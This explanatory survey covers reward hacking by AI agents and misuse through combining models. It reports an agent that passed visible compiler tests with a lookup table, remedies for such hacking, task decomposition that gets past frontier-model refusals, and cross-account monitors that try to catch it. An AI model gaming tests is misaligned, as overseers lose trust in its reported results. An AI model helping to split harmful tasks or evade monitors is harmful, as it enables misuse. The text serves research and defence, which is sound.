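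Some of the rise may have little to do with what the model reads in its context, because a separate search program used the visible score to select which versions to develop further. Such selection can cause hacking even if the model gets no feedback. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, analysed a method that draws many answers to the same prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grows, true quality can rise at first and then fall, because the answer kept is increasingly likely to be one whose score overstates its quality.

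In the main *SpecBench* study, an agent had to write a C compiler. At one point it produced a real compiler, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It later produced a program that recognized the visible test inputs and looked up the answers in a table. The search program selected this second program as the better compiler because it passed 97% of the visible tests, though it passed none of the hidden ones.

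### Can a model repair its own goal?

Gallego proposed having the model correct its instructions. The model answers a request under flawed instructions, then explains why its answer is good by those instructions. It then rewrites the instructions in light of all this and answers the original request again under the new version. In writing tasks with five models, the share of hacked answers fell from 59% to 3.2%, and writing quality stayed the same or improved. Simply telling the models not to hack left an average of about 42% of answers hacked.

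However, Gallego had planted the flaws. The instructions for a film review, for example, included what looked like internal scoring code that gave full marks for using a particular word. An answer counted as hacked if it contained the word. The model gave its first answer before it received any outside feedback, so there was no loop of the kind Pan, Jones and their co-authors described. Gallego also calls this in-context reward hacking, but a model that uses the word may only be following a strange instruction.

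The difference affects how far the remedy is likely to carry over. A planted line is visible, and the model can fix the instructions by deleting it. But the problem with an instruction to increase engagement is an omission, such as a missing rule against provoking people, so there is no faulty line to delete. In the invented example, a repaired goal would have to subtract three points for every unit of provocation, and the model could work out that penalty only with prior information about what the user valued.

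Wan and colleagues tested a remedy for missing rules in their simulated loops. Before acting, the model lists three to five safety rules that the task seems to need. It then writes several candidate actions, combines the better ones and revises the worse ones. Another model, GPT-4o, picks the best candidate, or stops the task if all of them break the rules. With GPT-4 as the agent, the share of runs with rising toxicity fell from 76% to 37%, and unsafe tool use fell from 22% to 7%. Listing the rules alone brought the toxicity figure down to 42%, which was most of the improvement. With three candidates per step, the full method took about 24 model calls per task instead of five. The tool-use results depend on two related OpenAI models, one choosing the actions and the other grading them.

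Asking a model to criticize its own work during a long search has been less reliable. In the Kernel-Bench study, the hacking rate fell from 78.5% to 59.1% when the agent paused to review its progress for signs of hacking after every improvement in the visible score. The same rule raised the rate from 44.1% to 64.8% on ALE-Bench, a set of algorithm-design problems.

Chen and colleagues instead changed the model's weights by adding examples with wrong tests to its training. Their usual training taught an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to improve its programs using test results, but it also increased the number of hacked revisions from 229 to 855. With the extra examples, the number after training was 85. The model then did slightly worse on a separate benchmark with correct tests, which the researchers attributed to it being more cautious about acting on feedback.

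## Can safe models be misused when they are combined?

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) argues that a person with a harmful aim can combine several models to get a result that none would produce alone, even if each has passed its own safety test.

Some harmful tasks have a hard part that is harmless by itself and a harmful part that is easy. A frontier model, one of the most capable models of its time, can do the hard part but is trained to refuse harmful requests and usually does. A weak model, in the paper's sense, is less capable but seldom refuses, so it can do the easy part. A user can split the task and give each part to the model best suited to it, which the researchers call task decomposition. The frontier model never gives a harmful answer, so nobody has to jailbreak it, and stricter refusal training would not help unless it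 also made the model refuse harmless work.

In 2023 Glukhov and others argued that refusals can't guarantee safety, because some harmful tasks consist entirely of harmless parts. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt extended the argument to tasks that include a part a frontier model would refuse, and tested it in experiments.

### What the adversary has and wants

Their threat model, a description of what an adversary can do, consists of a set of models, a record of past turns and a test that any output either passes or fails. At each turn, the adversary looks at the record, picks a model, sends it a prompt and adds the reply to the record. The adversary wins if a reply passes the test within a fixed number of turns, and loses otherwise. If the set holds only one model, this is ordinary misuse testing. A larger set helps the adversary only if its models have different strengths.

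The claim that safe models can be misused in combination would be trivial without some limit on the adversary. A person who could already write the harmful output could ask even the safest model to copy it, and that would count as misuse. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt describe two situations in which a limit is realistic. In one, the misuse is automated, so a person has to choose a strategy in advance and can't fix each output. In the other, models have become better than people at the task. The experiments mostly concern automation, so they measure what a fixed strategy can achieve rather than the abilities of a determined expert.

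When Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2025) published the paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, they added a definition of "safe": a model is safe for a task if it fails to accomplish that task by itself. They considered and rejected defining a safe model as one that always refuses to produce harmful output. A spell-checker would fail that standard, while a frontier model could meet it and still give dangerous new abilities to anyone who paired it with an open model.

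### Results from 2024

The largest experiment had 300 cases, each asking for a working program with a deliberate security flaw. The researchers paired three Claude 3 models, as frontier models, with five weak models that anyone could download. GPT-4 judged whether each program did its job and contained the flaw. All of these models are now long out of date. The table gives the percentage of cases that passed:

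| Weak model | Alone, whole task | Alone, task split | With Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0 | 3.3 | 42.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3 | 17.0 | 49.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3 | 16.3 | 31.3 |

Claude 3 Opus scored zero on its own, whether or not the researchers split the task. The Claude models nearly always refused. Most of the weak models nearly always answered, but they often lacked the skill to do the task. This fits the argument that weak and strong models have complementary strengths.

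Giving one model the whole task showed whether it was safe by itself. In another test, a single model did every part of the split task, to check whether splitting alone produces the gains. If splitting were enough, Llama 2 70B should have done about as well in this test as it did with Opus, but it reached only 3.3%. For Mistral and Mixtral, splitting the task without adding a second model made the results worse.

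The gains were smaller on 130 tasks that asked for hacking scripts. The best pair, Mixtral with Opus, succeeded on 21.5% of them, compared with 10.8% for Mixtral alone and 1.5% for Opus alone. Splitting each task into parts also explained more of the results here. Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest of the Claude models, rose from 3.8% to 10.8% when it did all the parts itself, partly because it refused less often. Adding Opus raised Haiku's success rate to 13.1%, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

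### How well the evidence fits the claim

Mistral 7B succeeded on 24.3% of the vulnerable-code cases without help, so by the researchers' own definition it was not safe for about a quarter of them. Adding Opus doubled that figure, which shows that a frontier model can make an unsafe model more dangerous, but this is a weaker claim than the one in the paper's title. Llama 2 70B is better evidence because it almost always failed alone. Even then, "safe" means only that the model failed on one attempt, since GPT-4 judged 12,000 outputs, or one per case for each of 40 set-ups. A model may fail many times before it succeeds, and Jones's later forecasts of rare misuse rest on this fact.

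Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt also concluded that misuse grows as either model improves, but their results fit this pattern only loosely. Llama 2 13B did worse than the 7B version, and Mixtral did worse than the smaller Mistral when paired with Opus. With Llama 2 70B, the three Claude models produced scores between 39.0% and 42.7%, a spread close to the margin of error. The hacking results for Mixtral fit the trend somewhat better.

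Claude 3 Opus wrote the programming and hacking tasks, and the researchers conceded that these varied less than human-written ones would. They used GPT-4 to judge the outputs because having experts label every one would have cost too much, and some of the researchers had trouble assessing the code without a model's help. In response to concerns about GPT-4's judgement, they noted that it was not among the models tested, that nobody had optimized the outputs to score well with it, and that its mistakes should affect single models and pairs alike.

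The last reply is the weakest, because a judge that rates polished code as working code would favour programs that began with a frontier model. But another experiment did not depend on GPT-4. The researchers combined two image generators to make explicit pictures and labelled the results themselves, in shuffled order and without knowing which system had made each one. The combination succeeded in 14% to 54% of cases, depending on the category, while neither generator got above 12% alone. Combining models therefore seems to raise the success rate, though the exact percentages for code are less certain.

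The experiment on political manipulation is weaker evidence. GPT-4 played the users whose opinions the tweets were supposed to change, based on the post histories of accounts in a Russian disinformation operation, so the experiment didn't measure the effect on real people. For one simulated user, Mistral reached 68.0% alone and 71.7% with Opus, so the second model added little. The gain was larger when the tweets had to work on two users at once, from 25.3% to 33.7%.

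The researchers had tried only mild jailbreaks, and acknowledged that stronger ones might have beaten the combinations on some tasks. They argued that combinations would still work on a model that nobody could jailbreak. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) later used biology and cybersecurity questions that frontier models consistently refuse, and found decomposition more effective than the best jailbreaks it tested.

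Publishing the method could help attackers. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt argued that secrecy would not stop adversaries from finding it, and that it was better to give the warning while models were less capable. They also said they had described only comparatively weak versions and had shared the results with leading AI companies. The earlier argument for publishing MultiMon was that it would help developers more than attackers. That is harder to argue here, because the frontier model's answers contain no mistake to correct.

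### Safety beyond the single model

If the danger depends on which models are available, a safety test can go out of date even when the tested model hasn't changed. Suppose a developer checks a frontier model against every weak model available in June. A better weak model released in December may use the frontier model's harmless answers in ways the earlier ones couldn't. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt therefore want developers to reassess a model for as long as it is in use, as each new model appears. This is a lot of work, since three frontier models and five weak ones make 15 pairs, each new weak model adds three more, and an adversary may combine more than two models.

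Narayanan and Kapoor made a broader argument three months earlier in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). They pointed out that a phishing email can look like any other email, with the harmful content on the page it links to. A model asked to write the email isn't shown that page, so it could prevent the misuse only by refusing to write emails. They concluded that defences belong mainly where attackers use the output, such as in email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses. They also thought that any model can be misused, so red-teaming should give early warning of what attackers will be able to do.

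Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that some safeguards make sense inside the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket rules for either are unhelpful. The disagreement is smaller than the titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that models should refuse to produce material that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. The 2024 experiments support their view that refusals can't cover everything, but they don't show that refusals are useless, because Opus might have done the whole task itself if it hadn't refused.

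Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt moved closer to this view in the 2025 version, which treats safety as a property of the whole set of available models. They suggested that platforms could use frontier models to find and remove harmful material, such as vulnerable code on GitHub. This would be expensive, require many organizations to take part, and miss anything an attacker uses privately. The defender also sees only the harmless requests sent to the frontier model, not what a weak model produces on the attacker's own computer.

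A developer who removed every ability that could contribute to harm would have little left to release. For example, the ability to explain a complicated server log clearly could help a weak model attack the server, but it could also help the server's owner find and fix a fault. The researchers recommend weighing benefits against risks, and they cite proposals to judge a model by its marginal risk, which is how much it adds to the harm people can already do. Their results complicate this assessment, because a model can add a lot of risk even if it never misbehaves.

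Jones returned to the subject at Anthropic as last author of *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026). The paper found that even strong safeguards on a frontier model's answers do not remove the risk that the model will add to the harmful capabilities of open models.

### Detecting a task spread over many requests

A company that runs a frontier model can still look for patterns in the harmless requests. Most monitors check one conversation at a time, so they can miss a task that is split across several. The 2025 benchmark also tested a monitor that tracked queries across separate conversations, but decomposition still often evaded it.

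Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, had more success by pooling evidence from many accounts. Their system gives each new request a suspicion score and groups it with similar requests from other users. When a group contains enough moderately suspicious requests, a language model reads them together and decides whether they belong to one campaign. In simulated traffic, the system caught distributed attacks about 30% earlier than standard monitors and added almost no delay to about 99% of requests. Its advantage narrowed as ordinary traffic grew. Investigators have done similar work by hand. In a 2025 case that Brown and colleagues describe, Anthropic uncovered a hacking campaign against thirty targets by connecting evidence from separate sessions.

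*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) tracks what a user has obtained instead of what the user claims to want. Experts list the components that a harmful project would need, and the system records which of them each user has collected across sessions. If a project needs five components and someone gets two in March and two more in June, the record shows four out of five, however many ordinary sessions came between. Those ordinary sessions would have lowered an average suspicion score. The method requires a list of dangerous projects in advance and relies on the attacker using only one account.

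Such systems can also block innocent people. Suppose one account in 100,000 belongs to an attacker and a monitor wrongly flags one innocent account in 1,000. Even if it catches every attacker, it will flag about 100 innocent accounts for each one. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) shows that a company can strengthen protection without blocking more innocent users if ordinary requests for a given function keep coming from recognizable groups of users, because a request from an unfamiliar group then stands out. If ordinary requests also come from groups the company can't recognize, stronger protection necessarily blocks more innocent users.

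Tests of these monitors therefore need harmless tasks that look like the harmful ones. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) includes 582 harmful tasks split into several requests and 583 ordinary tasks with the same structure, so a monitor can't do well just by flagging anything long. A harder version mixes ordinary requests with the harmful ones.

### When the weak model is no longer weak

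The 2024 argument assumed that models without reliable refusals were also much less capable, but open models are now close behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that on December 3, 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a public closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

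An adversary now needs a frontier model's help for fewer tasks, because an open model can do more of them alone. For example, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 the open model GLM 5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. Combinations now matter most for tasks at the limit of what closed models can do. But that limit keeps rising, and a pair of stronger models may be able to do things that neither could do in 2024.

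Developers of open models can try to limit what their models know. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training. On the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%, so the general improvement between models far outweighed the effect of the removal. An adversary can also choose another model. DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, and no developer can recall an open model from people who have already downloaded it.
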